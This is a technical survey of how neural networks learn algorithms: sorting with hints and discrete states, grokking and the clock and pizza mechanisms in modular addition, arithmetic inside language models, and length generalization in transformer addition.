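The network tracks the order of the items with pointers and leaves the numbers in place. Each item points to the one before it in the current order, and the first item points to itself. For every step, the benchmark provides "hints", which are these pointers plus markers for the item being inserted and the place where it goes. A node can compare itself with all the others at once, so finding the right slot takes one step, and sorting a list of *n* items takes *n* − 1 steps.

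Hints resemble the traces of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, but they constrain the network much less. The training loss adds the error in the hints to the error in the final answer, so a network can do badly on the hints and still lower its loss by getting the answer right. The nodes' continuous vectors also pass from each step to the next and can carry information unrelated to the hints.

Veličković and colleagues trained on lists of 16 items and tested on lists of 64, and sorting was among the hardest tasks. A message-passing network that scored above 90% on most algorithms at the training size found only 12% of the correct pointers on the longer lists, averaged over four sorting algorithms. The best of their five networks found 72%. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, raised the average over all 30 algorithms from 51% to 74%, but their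 network scored only 60% on sorting. In early experiments, its pointers often failed to form any valid order on longer lists, so they changed the output step to push the pointers towards a valid order.

The best score for sorting then came from a network trained only on inputs and outputs, without hints, in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023). The loss included a term that pushed the network to treat two lists alike if their items were in the same relative order. The network predicted 98.7% of the pointers correctly, compared with 95.2% for the previous best. This is still some way from reliable sorting, because if errors were independent, only about 43% of lists of 64 items would be entirely correct.

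Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also found that, without hints, nearly all the pointers in the final answer were in place after the first few steps. With hints, a network trained on insertion sort updated its hints roughly one after another, as the algorithm does, but its predictions of the final answer were not closely tied to them. They suggested that the network might be treating the hints and the answer as separate tasks.

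### Sorted by step four

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the benchmark's official network on insertion sort and recorded the two parts of the loss separately. The error in the final answer fell quickly, but the error in the hints hardly changed, and the accuracy of a typical hint stayed low at every step.

They then applied the decoder for the final answer to the vectors at each earlier step, without otherwise changing the run, for 64 lists of 16 numbers. The decoder already gave a fully sorted list for 5 of them at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort itself finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. That is about what one would expect, since it can finish a step early only if the last number is the largest, which is true of one list in 16 on average.

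The network therefore had the answer long before the algorithm it was supposed to follow could have produced it. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behaviour and treat it as a shortcut. They note that they ran the decoder at steps where it does not normally run, and that an early answer does not show how the network sorts. They also show losses for only 1,000 training steps, but the benchmark's standard training runs for 10,000, so the hints might have improved later.

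The form of the answer suggests what the shortcut could be. Each item has to point to its predecessor, the largest item smaller than itself. Every node receives messages from all the others, and the benchmark's better networks combine messages by taking the maximum, so a node could find its predecessor in a single step. This is a valid way to sort, and in parallel it is much faster than insertion sort, but it requires telling close numbers apart. In a list of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1, the closest two differ by about 1/255 on average; in a list of 64, they differ by about 1/4,095. A network that learned to separate numbers on short lists may confuse close neighbours on longer ones, and two items might then point to the same predecessor. Nobody has confirmed that the benchmark's networks sort this way, but it would explain both the early answers and the invalid orders that Ibarz and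 colleagues saw.

### Rounding the state after every step

To make a network follow insertion sort, Mylonas and Spyropoulos stopped it from carrying continuous vectors from one step to the next. In their design, the items are nodes in a chain, and each node exchanges messages only with its neighbours. A node has a number and one of six states, which give its current role in the algorithm. It may be the left or the right member of the pair being compared, the item that marks how far the sorting has got, the item after that one, or an item with no role. The sixth state is for the start of an insertion, when the marked item is also the right member of the pair.

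Given the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, whose first three numbers are already in order, the network compares 6 with 3 and swaps them, then does the same with 4 and 3. It compares 2 with 3, leaves them in place, and moves on to 7. At each step it computes a new vector for each node and rounds it to four bits, which encode one of the six states. Only these bits reach the next step.

The network moves the numbers separately, setting a gate in each direction on every link in the chain to control whether a node takes its neighbour's number. If both gates on a link open, the two numbers swap. At test time the network rounds each gate to 0 or 1, so a swap copies the numbers exactly. Gates left at 0.99 would turn 6 and 3 into 3.03 and 5.97, and later swaps would blur them further. Ordinary code supplies a bit for each link showing which number is larger, so the network doesn't have to learn to compare numbers.

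The researchers trained this network on lists of 16 random numbers, and it sorted every test list at lengths 16, 64 and 128. The rounded states and the numbers were also correct at every step, with the network working from its own earlier outputs throughout. The longer lists are a harder test than their lengths suggest, because the network makes at most one swap per step. A random list of 16 takes about 70 steps and one of 128 takes about 4,200, so a list eight times longer needs nearly 60 times as many steps.

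Rounding was not enough by itself. The next item must wait until the current insertion ends, which can happen at the far end of the chain, too far away for its neighbours to pass on that information. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore added a node that receives information from every link and broadcasts to every item. During training, they also gave this node its own target, whether the current insertion was continuing or had ended. When they removed that target and kept everything else, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16. The node still had access to all the information it needed, and the network still received the correct states and numbers at every training step, but it did not learn to detect when an insertion had ended.

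Their tests also leave it unclear whether the network can sort longer lists. The extra node takes a softmax average over all the links, so the link being compared can get less weight as the chain grows. If it scores 8 points higher than every other link, it gets over 99% of the weight in a chain of 16, about 96% in a chain of 128, and only 23% in a chain of 10,000, where the signal that ends an insertion could disappear. They do not report the actual margin, which may be larger. But a design whose states are all discrete can still have a continuous step between them that weakens as the list grows.

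### The same idea on graphs

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted their design from the one in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024). The earlier design also rounds the state of every node and link after each step and keeps numbers apart from states. It uses hard attention, so each node receives exactly one message, from the neighbour with the highest score, instead of a weighted average, and a longer list or larger graph can't dilute the message.

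They tested it on six graph problems, including shortest paths, but not on sorting. They trained on graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs with up to 1,600. Averaged over five random starts, it got every node right in 100% of the graphs, for every problem and size. On the shortest-path problem with 1,600 nodes, an earlier network got 84.5% of the nodes right but did not get any graph entirely right.

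Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also trained a version without rounding, a test that Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not report for insertion sort. That version did no better than the earlier networks on any of the problems. Rounding therefore seems necessary but not sufficient in designs like these.

Hard attention and rounding together make it possible to prove that the network is correct, by much the same reasoning as recursion did in 2017. A node's next state depends only on its current state, the states of its links and the one message it receives, and each of these comes from a finite list. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could therefore check that the network handled every combination as the algorithm would. Ordinary code marks the link with the smallest or largest number at each node, and they also checked that the network prefers the marked link when the states are otherwise equal. The trained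 networks passed both checks, so they will run the algorithm correctly on a graph of any size. The continuous state disappears at the start of each call in the recursive bubble sort and at the end of each step here, so in both cases it never lasts long enough for its behaviour to depend on the size of the input.

These networks learned their internal signals without a separate target like the one insertion sort needed. The choice of problems may partly explain why. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova rewrote the hints for one algorithm to remove facts about the graph as a whole, and left such global facts for future work. In insertion sort, whether the current insertion has ended is a global fact of this kind.

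Both designs relied on the correct intermediate states during training. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried training without them, they chose the easiest case, breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node. None of their networks reached a perfect score on validation graphs. The best ones used their states to label distance from the start, so a network with *k* states worked only up to about distance *k*. Breadth-first search needs only two node states and two link states. A network limited to that many would have no spare states to label distances, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that a perfect score on sufficiently varied graphs would then mean it had learned a correct procedure for graphs of any size.

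## Modular addition: an algorithm found by training and read out of the weights

The sorting and graph networks that researchers proved correct had learned from the recorded steps of known algorithms. A network trained only on modular addition questions and their answers learned a procedure it had not been shown, which researchers then worked out from its weights.

Modular addition wraps round, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 61 comes after 60, so the network could add new pairs correctly only by learning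 how the symbols relate.

The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer turns each input symbol into a vector. Attention layers then move information from one symbol's position to another, and layers of neurons process it there. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. This transformer had one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. It scored each of the 113 possible answers, and an argmax picked the highest.

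### A late jump

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the late jump in accuracy on unseen questions that made such tasks famous, and named it "grokking". They trained a transformer on half of all the questions in division modulo 97, and it answered nearly all of these correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step 1,000,000.

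The delay depended on the amount of training data. With plenty of data, accuracy on new questions rose along with accuracy on the training questions. For one task, near the smallest training set that worked, removing 1% of the data added 40 to 50% to the typical time before the jump. For some formulas, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the jump never came, even when the network trained on 95% of the table. As with the Neural GPU, a network could score perfectly on the training data without having learned the rule.

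### Adding angles

The network for addition modulo 113 also memorised its training questions quickly, but it began to answer new questions correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Nanda and colleagues then examined the weights to find out how it added.

Imagine 113 points evenly spaced around a circle. The network places the number *a* at the point *ka* steps round from the start, where *k* is a fixed whole number called the frequency. It does this by storing the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the wrap at 113 takes care of itself because a full turn changes nothing. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the summed angle. With *w* = 2π*k*/113, they are

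`cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)`

`sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)`

The network compares this angle with the angle of every possible answer *c*:

`cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)`

The score is 1 if *c* is the right answer, because the leftover angle is zero, and less than 1 for every other *c*.

The algorithm can be worked by hand on a clock face, with modulus 12 and frequency 1. To add 8 and 6, it starts with their angles, 240° and 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The first identity gives 0.5 × 1 − 0 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.87 + 0 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.87 each, and the answer 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

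### Margins, and how argmax makes an inexact calculation exact

On the clock face, the right answer scores 0.13 higher than its neighbours, a difference called the margin. With 113 points on the circle, the neighbours are only 3.2° away, and the margin is only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. It falls roughly as the inverse square of the modulus, so doubling the modulus cuts it to about a quarter.

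Changing the frequency doesn't help. Since 113 is prime, each frequency only rearranges the numbers around the circle, and some wrong answer always ends up next to the right one. At frequency 14, for example, the near-tie is with answers off by 8.

Combining frequencies does help, because each one has a near-tie with a different wrong answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its final score for each answer adds up the five cosines. The real network weights them somewhat unequally, but with equal weights the scores are:

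| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Off by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Off by 8 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| Off by 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than the one that is off by 16, so the margin is now 5 − 2.59 = 2.41, about 1,600 times the margin with a single frequency.

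The margin determines how accurate the network has to be. If every score is off by less than half the margin, argmax still returns the right answer. Errors would have to stay below 0.0008 with one frequency, but can be as large as 1.2 with five. A network with real-valued weights can therefore compute approximately and still give the exact answer every time. The leaky adder also had an argmax, but its errors grew with every digit until they crossed the margin. This transformer does the same amount of computation for every question, so its errors don't build up.

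### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues tested their interpretation by changing parts of the network and measuring the loss, which started at 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. Removing any other single frequency did not raise it, and removing all the others at once cut it by 70%, which suggests that they were noise.

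According to the formulas, the neurons should influence the scores along only ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. A sum of the five cosines, with a weight fitted to each, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

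This account is weakest on the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require. Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the layer of neurons computes those products from its inputs. They did find that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the cosines and sines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in output, and accuracy did not change when they replaced the neurons with those formulas.

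### Why the jump comes late

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could track how the algorithm developed during training. At each stage, they removed these frequencies from the scores and measured how much worse the network did on its training questions. For the first 1,400 passes, it did no worse, so it was relying on memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it did steadily worse without the frequencies, while its accuracy on new questions stayed low. The network was building the circular algorithm, but the memorised answers were still interfering. Accuracy on new questions jumped only after that, as the memorised answers faded.

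They attributed the change to weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Memorising takes larger weights than the circular algorithm, which reuses the same few waves for every question, so weight decay gradually favours the algorithm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops the same comparison between a memorising and a generalising circuit. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, looked at the overall size of the weights. Training loss is typically low whenever the weights are large, but test loss is low only within a band of sizes, so a network can fit its training data long before its weights reach that band. This explanation let them produce grokking on images and text and remove it from arithmetic.

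Weight decay can't fully explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most dramatic example. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) lists other cases of grokking without it, including one that does not use gradient descent.

*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves end to end that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which fits a linear formula while penalising large weights. Ridge regression has no algorithm to discover, so a late jump in accuracy is not in itself evidence that a network has found one. For modular addition, that evidence comes from the weights. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reviews ways to speed up the jump, including one that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient and makes grokking more than 50 times faster. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of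 Grokking* (2026) reports faster learning when the network is restricted in advance so that it has less freedom to memorise.

Predicting the length of the delay is harder. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes this as an open question in earlier work and proposes a theory. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the delay as a competition between the time a network needs to memorise and the time it needs to generalise.

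### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found another method in some of them. They called it "pizza" because it works inside the circle instead of along its edge, and they named the trigonometric method above the "clock" algorithm.

A pizza network starts with the same circles but averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The direction of the line through the centre and the midpoint depends only on the sum. On the clock face, 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°, and their midpoint is in the direction of 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2, and their midpoint is in the direction of 30°, which doubles to 60° as well.

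Opposite points cause trouble. Both 8 + 2 and 7 + 1 have their midpoint exactly at the centre, so the method can't tell the answers 10 and 8 apart. In the formula for the scores, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

`|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))`

The factor is close to zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on a circle. Using several frequencies again makes up for this, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

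The architecture influenced which method a network learned. The clock method requires multiplication, which attention makes possible, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which neurons can compute easily. Networks whose attention was fixed in advance tended to learn the pizza method and those with standard attention tended to learn the clock, but small differences in width or attention strength could change which one a network learned. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas at once, and others did something more complicated.

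The "pizza" label can be an incomplete description of a network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found that the overall scores of a network with this label fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula. The neurons carried a second, weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which boosted the right answer where pizza is weakest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks do the same thing at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together single out one answer. This is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Whether two networks have learned "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the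 description is, a problem that doesn't arise in the same way when a synthesizer outputs source code.

### Proofs computed from the weights

An explanation of a network can also shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a different task, training 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

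Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend much more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to. They used part of this explanation to write a proof that needs only about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer than checking every input. The proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, and the actual average is 99.92%. Proofs with about 2^21 operations used more of the explanation but guaranteed only about 70%.

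The guarantees weaken because no explanation covers everything in the weights. The unexplained parts have little effect in practice, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way. These worst cases add up across the network, and Gross and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. The guarantee also concerns average accuracy, so the network may still give some wrong answers, and the guarantee doesn't identify which.

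Yip and colleagues applied the idea to the layer of neurons that Nanda and colleagues had left unexplained. In a pizza network, they found, each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve. In their notation, where *k* includes the factor 2π/59, that area is

`∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c))`

ReLU replaces a neuron's total with zero if it is negative. φ runs once round the circle, and each neuron covers a small part of it. The layer thus doubles the angle by adding up the areas of rectangles.

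From this they calculated an upper limit on the layer's error without running any inputs. The limit was between 48% and 70% of the typical size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The limit confirms that the explanation is at least partly right, but it is too loose to prove that the network always gives the right answer. Only 100 of the 151 networks they trained had the structure cleanly.

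*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of networks trained on related operations, such as combining rearrangements of four objects. A more complete explanation of how these networks work led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds, so such proofs can help researchers choose between rival explanations.

For addition modulo 113, running a network on all 12,769 inputs is enough to establish whether it is right. If every answer is correct, that is exact learning in the strict sense, and no further proof is needed. Compact proofs for this task are practice for tasks with too many inputs to check.

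### Short sums inside language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from general text, and parts of the circular algorithm appear in them too. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models of six to eight billion weights on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

These models represent a number as a position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a position along a line, which together form a kind of helix. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the line helps to separate numbers such as 14 and 114, which have the same position on every circle. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum, then replaced its internal vector for the first number with a nine-value helix description of a different number. This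 raised the score of the answer to the new sum by up to 7.2 points on average, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's real vector for the new number. In GPT-J, attention mostly carries the two helices to the end of the question, the middle layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities.

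Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", neither following a robust algorithm nor memorising the sums. They found that about 200 neurons per layer were enough to explain most correct answers, and matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns. For example, one neuron is active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, many such small boosts add up in favour of 158.

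The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when both numbers are odd counts as a heuristic in one account and as a reader of positions on the circle with period 2 in the other. The circular algorithm also works by adding up partial clues, none of which is enough alone. In the network for modulus 113, the combined clues favor the correct answer by a large margin, whereas GPT-J gets about one sum in five wrong. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined sums of several numbers and found that a model's internal vectors cluster into a region for each digit, and that many of the errors occur in the zones between regions, where margins are small.

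In 2025, Anthropic researchers used the method in *Circuit Tracing* to trace how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer as roughly 92. Another found the last digit from something like a stored addition table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which was not what the researchers had traced. They traced a replacement model trained to imitate parts of the original, so their account is approximate.

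A model may represent values on a circle without using that circle to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months on a circle, but instead of turning that circle by six months, it adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When they transferred the internal result of a months question into an ordinary sum, the model often answered 14, and sometimes 114. The model can't reliably do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

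*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports a similar gap in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal vectors recovered the last digits of the two inputs 87.0% and 98.1% of the time, but the last digit of their sum only 12.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The circles therefore carry over to language models much better than the exactness does. People who think that deep learning in general searches for programs have made the best-understood network a favourite example, but it solves an unusually tidy problem. Its numbers are 113 separate symbols, so it has no digits or carries and can't receive a number outside that list. Llama3.1-8B similarly reads each whole number up to 999 as a single symbol, and the experiments on it stayed within that range. A network can answer every question on a fixed list correctly without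 having a method for longer numbers.

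## Adding and multiplying long numbers with transformers

To add numbers of any length, a transformer has to read them digit by digit. Given "653+49=", it turns each of the seven symbols into a vector, adds information about the symbol's position, and passes the vectors through its layers of attention and neurons. The vector at "=" then gives a score for every possible next symbol, and an argmax picks the highest. The transformer appends that symbol to the text and runs all its layers again to get the next one, until it outputs an end symbol.

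A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can take before it outputs a digit. Schoolbook addition needs one step per column when a carry travels the whole length of a number. 444 + 555 is 999, but 444 + 556 is 1000, so the last digit of an input can change the first digit of the answer. A network that writes its answer from left to right has to account for such carries before it writes the first digit. Attention can reach any position in one layer, but each column's carry depends on the carry before it, and six layers can't follow a hundred such steps one after another. The network has to learn a method with fewer consecutive steps or write down intermediate results as it goes.

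### Writing the answer backwards

Writing the units digit first removes much of this difficulty, because the network can then work out the carry into each column from the column it has just finished. If the two digits there add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. If they add up to exactly 9, there is a carry if the answer digit is 0 and none if it is 9. Each new digit therefore depends on five earlier symbols, however long the numbers are, and the network doesn't have to store the carry in a continuous vector from one column to the next.

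Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* that a step of reversed addition needs a fixed number of symbols, whereas a step of ordinary addition needs more as the numbers get longer.

### Lining up the columns

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* that standard transformers struggled to add long numbers, even with reversed digits and several million examples. They suspected that the networks could not tell which digits belonged in the same column. A transformer usually receives each symbol's position in the whole text, so the units digit of the second number might be symbol 5 in one sum and symbol 50 in another.

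One remedy is to put a letter before every digit, so that 653 + 49 becomes a6b5c3 + a0b4c9 and matching letters mark a column. These "index hints" double the length of the text, and the transformer must also output the letters. In 2024 Yongchao Zhou and colleagues combined them with changes to the position encoding, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, and got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. The result depended heavily on the random initial weights. According to McLeish and colleagues, some of these networks were nearly perfect at 100 digits while others got nothing right at 90.

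Two groups then independently encoded each digit's column in its position information. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gives all the digits in a column the same position number. In 653 + 049, with the answer written backwards as 2070, the 3, the 9 and the answer's 2 might all have position number 8, and the next column to the left would have 7. To write the next digit, the network only has to look for digits whose position number is one lower than that of the digit it just wrote. During training, the numbering starts at a random point so that the network also learns vectors for high position numbers that short sums would otherwise never reach. The method still has a length limit, because position numbers beyond the chosen maximum have no trained vectors.

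Cho and colleagues counted a length as reached if the median network got more than 95% of sums exactly right. Networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits reached 70 digits, those trained on up to 20 reached 135, and those trained on up to 30 reached 200, the longest that the position numbers allowed. They also proved that a single layer with two attention heads can add numbers whose length is exponential in the size of its vectors. In practice, networks with one to five layers did about equally well, and a six-layer network did slightly worse.

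The Abacus embeddings of McLeish and colleagues similarly encode each digit's position relative to the start of its number. After training on up to 20 digits, their transformers added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and generalized to 120-digit numbers.

McLeish and colleagues also fed the original input back in at every layer and ran the same layers more than once. This raised average accuracy on sums beyond the training lengths, up to 100 digits, from 92.9% to 99.1%. Their best network ran eight layers twice, so it was no deeper than the 16-layer network it beat, and it ran the same number of steps however long the numbers were. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, used more loops for longer inputs, much as the Neural GPU applies its update more times. This helped considerably on tasks with a known step-by-step solution.

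Column numbering doesn't carry over well to other tasks. McLeish and colleagues found that it gave nearly perfect multiplication up to the training length of 15 digits, but almost no correct products beyond it. Transformers trained to sort lists of up to 10 numbers, each with up to 10 digits, sorted fewer than 5% of the test lists correctly when both limits rose to 30.

### Keeping a scratchpad

A scratchpad is text that the network writes before its answer. A simple example is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. For 0101, the network writes 0, 1, 1, 0. Each bit is the parity of the input so far, so the last bit is the answer. To write a bit, the network needs only the previous scratchpad bit and the next input bit. A two-state machine like the carry machine can compute parity, and the scratchpad stores that machine's state as a discrete symbol. The argmax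 that picks each symbol rounds the state after every step.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* that transformers without a scratchpad did no better than guessing on strings slightly longer than those in training. With a scratchpad, the better of them worked up to 35 bits, and with coupled position numbers too, they were nearly perfect up to 100 bits.

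The same combination worked for adding many numbers. The scratchpad holds running totals, so the network never adds more than two numbers at a time. For 12 + 34 + 56, it writes 12, 46 and 102. Each digit has two position numbers, one for its column and one for the number it belongs to. Cho and colleagues trained on up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits, and the median network got at least 90% of sums right with up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. Networks with the same scratchpad but other kinds of position information already failed at 13 numbers of 13 digits.

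Multiplying two long numbers was harder. Transformers trained on problems of up to 10 digits by 10 digits had a median accuracy of at least 78.55% on problem sizes up to 20 digits by 15. An answer counted as right only if the scratchpad was also right.

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, designed a scratchpad that could in principle hold any algorithm. Each line is a copy of the previous one with a small change, like the tape of a Turing machine from one step to the next. For 27 + 58, it goes roughly like this, where h stands for a 7 under the machine's head, i for an 8, c for a 2 and f for a 5:

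```
27+58
2h+5i (1,5)
c+f   (0,85)
85
```

The brackets hold the carry and the part of the answer found so far. Hou and colleagues chose this design because transformers with the right position information can copy strings much longer than those in training. In their transformer, some attention heads see only the last few symbols, and the rest see everything but have no position information. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, it got 98% of 100-digit sums right. It also multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit and three-digit numbers with about 97% accuracy.

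A 100-digit sum takes about 100 lines, so 98% accuracy overall means each line is right about 99.98% of the time. The lines average about 150 digits, so the scratchpad for one sum is about 15,000 symbols long. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that text of this length is not useful in real applications.

They also trained transformers on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The networks predicted a single step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training, but the researchers didn't test whether the networks could run a machine for many steps.

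The supporting proof shows that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine for a long time if no short string of symbols appears twice on the tape. The method finds where the last few symbols appeared earlier and copies whatever followed them. In a number such as 1111…1, the same short string appears in many places, so a match doesn't identify the right one. Hou and colleagues tested on random digits, which rarely cause this problem. The proof doesn't cover the repeated-digit numbers that Papazov and colleagues use in their stricter test.

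### Training on its own answers

Lee and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on short problems, had it answer slightly longer ones, added its answers to the training data and repeated the process. They supplied correct answers only for the short problems, and they did not change the position information or the architecture.

For reversed addition, training started with numbers of up to 16 digits and added one digit per round, with 50,000 new problems each time. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits. The same method extended string copying from 10 digits to more than 120.

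Accuracy collapsed on other tasks because each round's mistakes became training data for the next. In ordinary left-to-right addition, this happened within ten rounds. The wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded any answer more than a couple of digits shorter than the longest in its batch. This extended addition from 10 digits to 75, with accuracy above 98% for up to 70 digits.

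Multiplication, with its intermediate steps written out, needed a stronger filter. Lee and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. A single network correctly solved 31% of problems with 5 and 6 digits, while 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both filters, the networks went from 5 × 5 digits to nearly perfect multiplication at 9 × 9 digits after 31 rounds. A better schedule reached 10 × 10 digits in 19 rounds. Without any filter, accuracy on 6 × 6 digits was 13.7% after seven rounds.

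The method has no obvious stopping point, but each new length needs another round of training, so it does not show that the network has learned a procedure that works for every length. Voting also removes only the mistakes on which the networks disagree. Averaging copies of the Neural GPU had the same limit, because all the copies failed on long carries.

### How far beyond the training length

Papazov and colleagues summarize this research by saying that transformers can handle numbers 2 to 7 times as long as those they were trained on. An earlier version of their work, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, gave a range of 2 to 3 times. That was too low, because position coupling and Abacus embeddings had both passed 6 times in 2024.

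| Method and task | Digits in training | Digits reached | Ratio | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position coupling, addition | 10 | 70 | 7 | above 95% |
| Position coupling, addition | 30 | 200 | 6.7 | above 95% |
| Position coupling, addition | 160 | 500 | 3.1 | above 95% |
| Abacus embeddings, addition | 20 | 100 | 5 | up to 99% |
| Index hints and other changes, addition | 40 | 100 | 2.5 | above 98% |
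| Turing program, addition | 50 | 100 | 2 | 98% |
| Turing program, multiplication by 3 digits | 50 | 100 | 2 | 97% |
| Scratchpad with coupling, multiplication | 10 × 10 | 20 × 15 | 1.5 to 2 | at least 78.55% |

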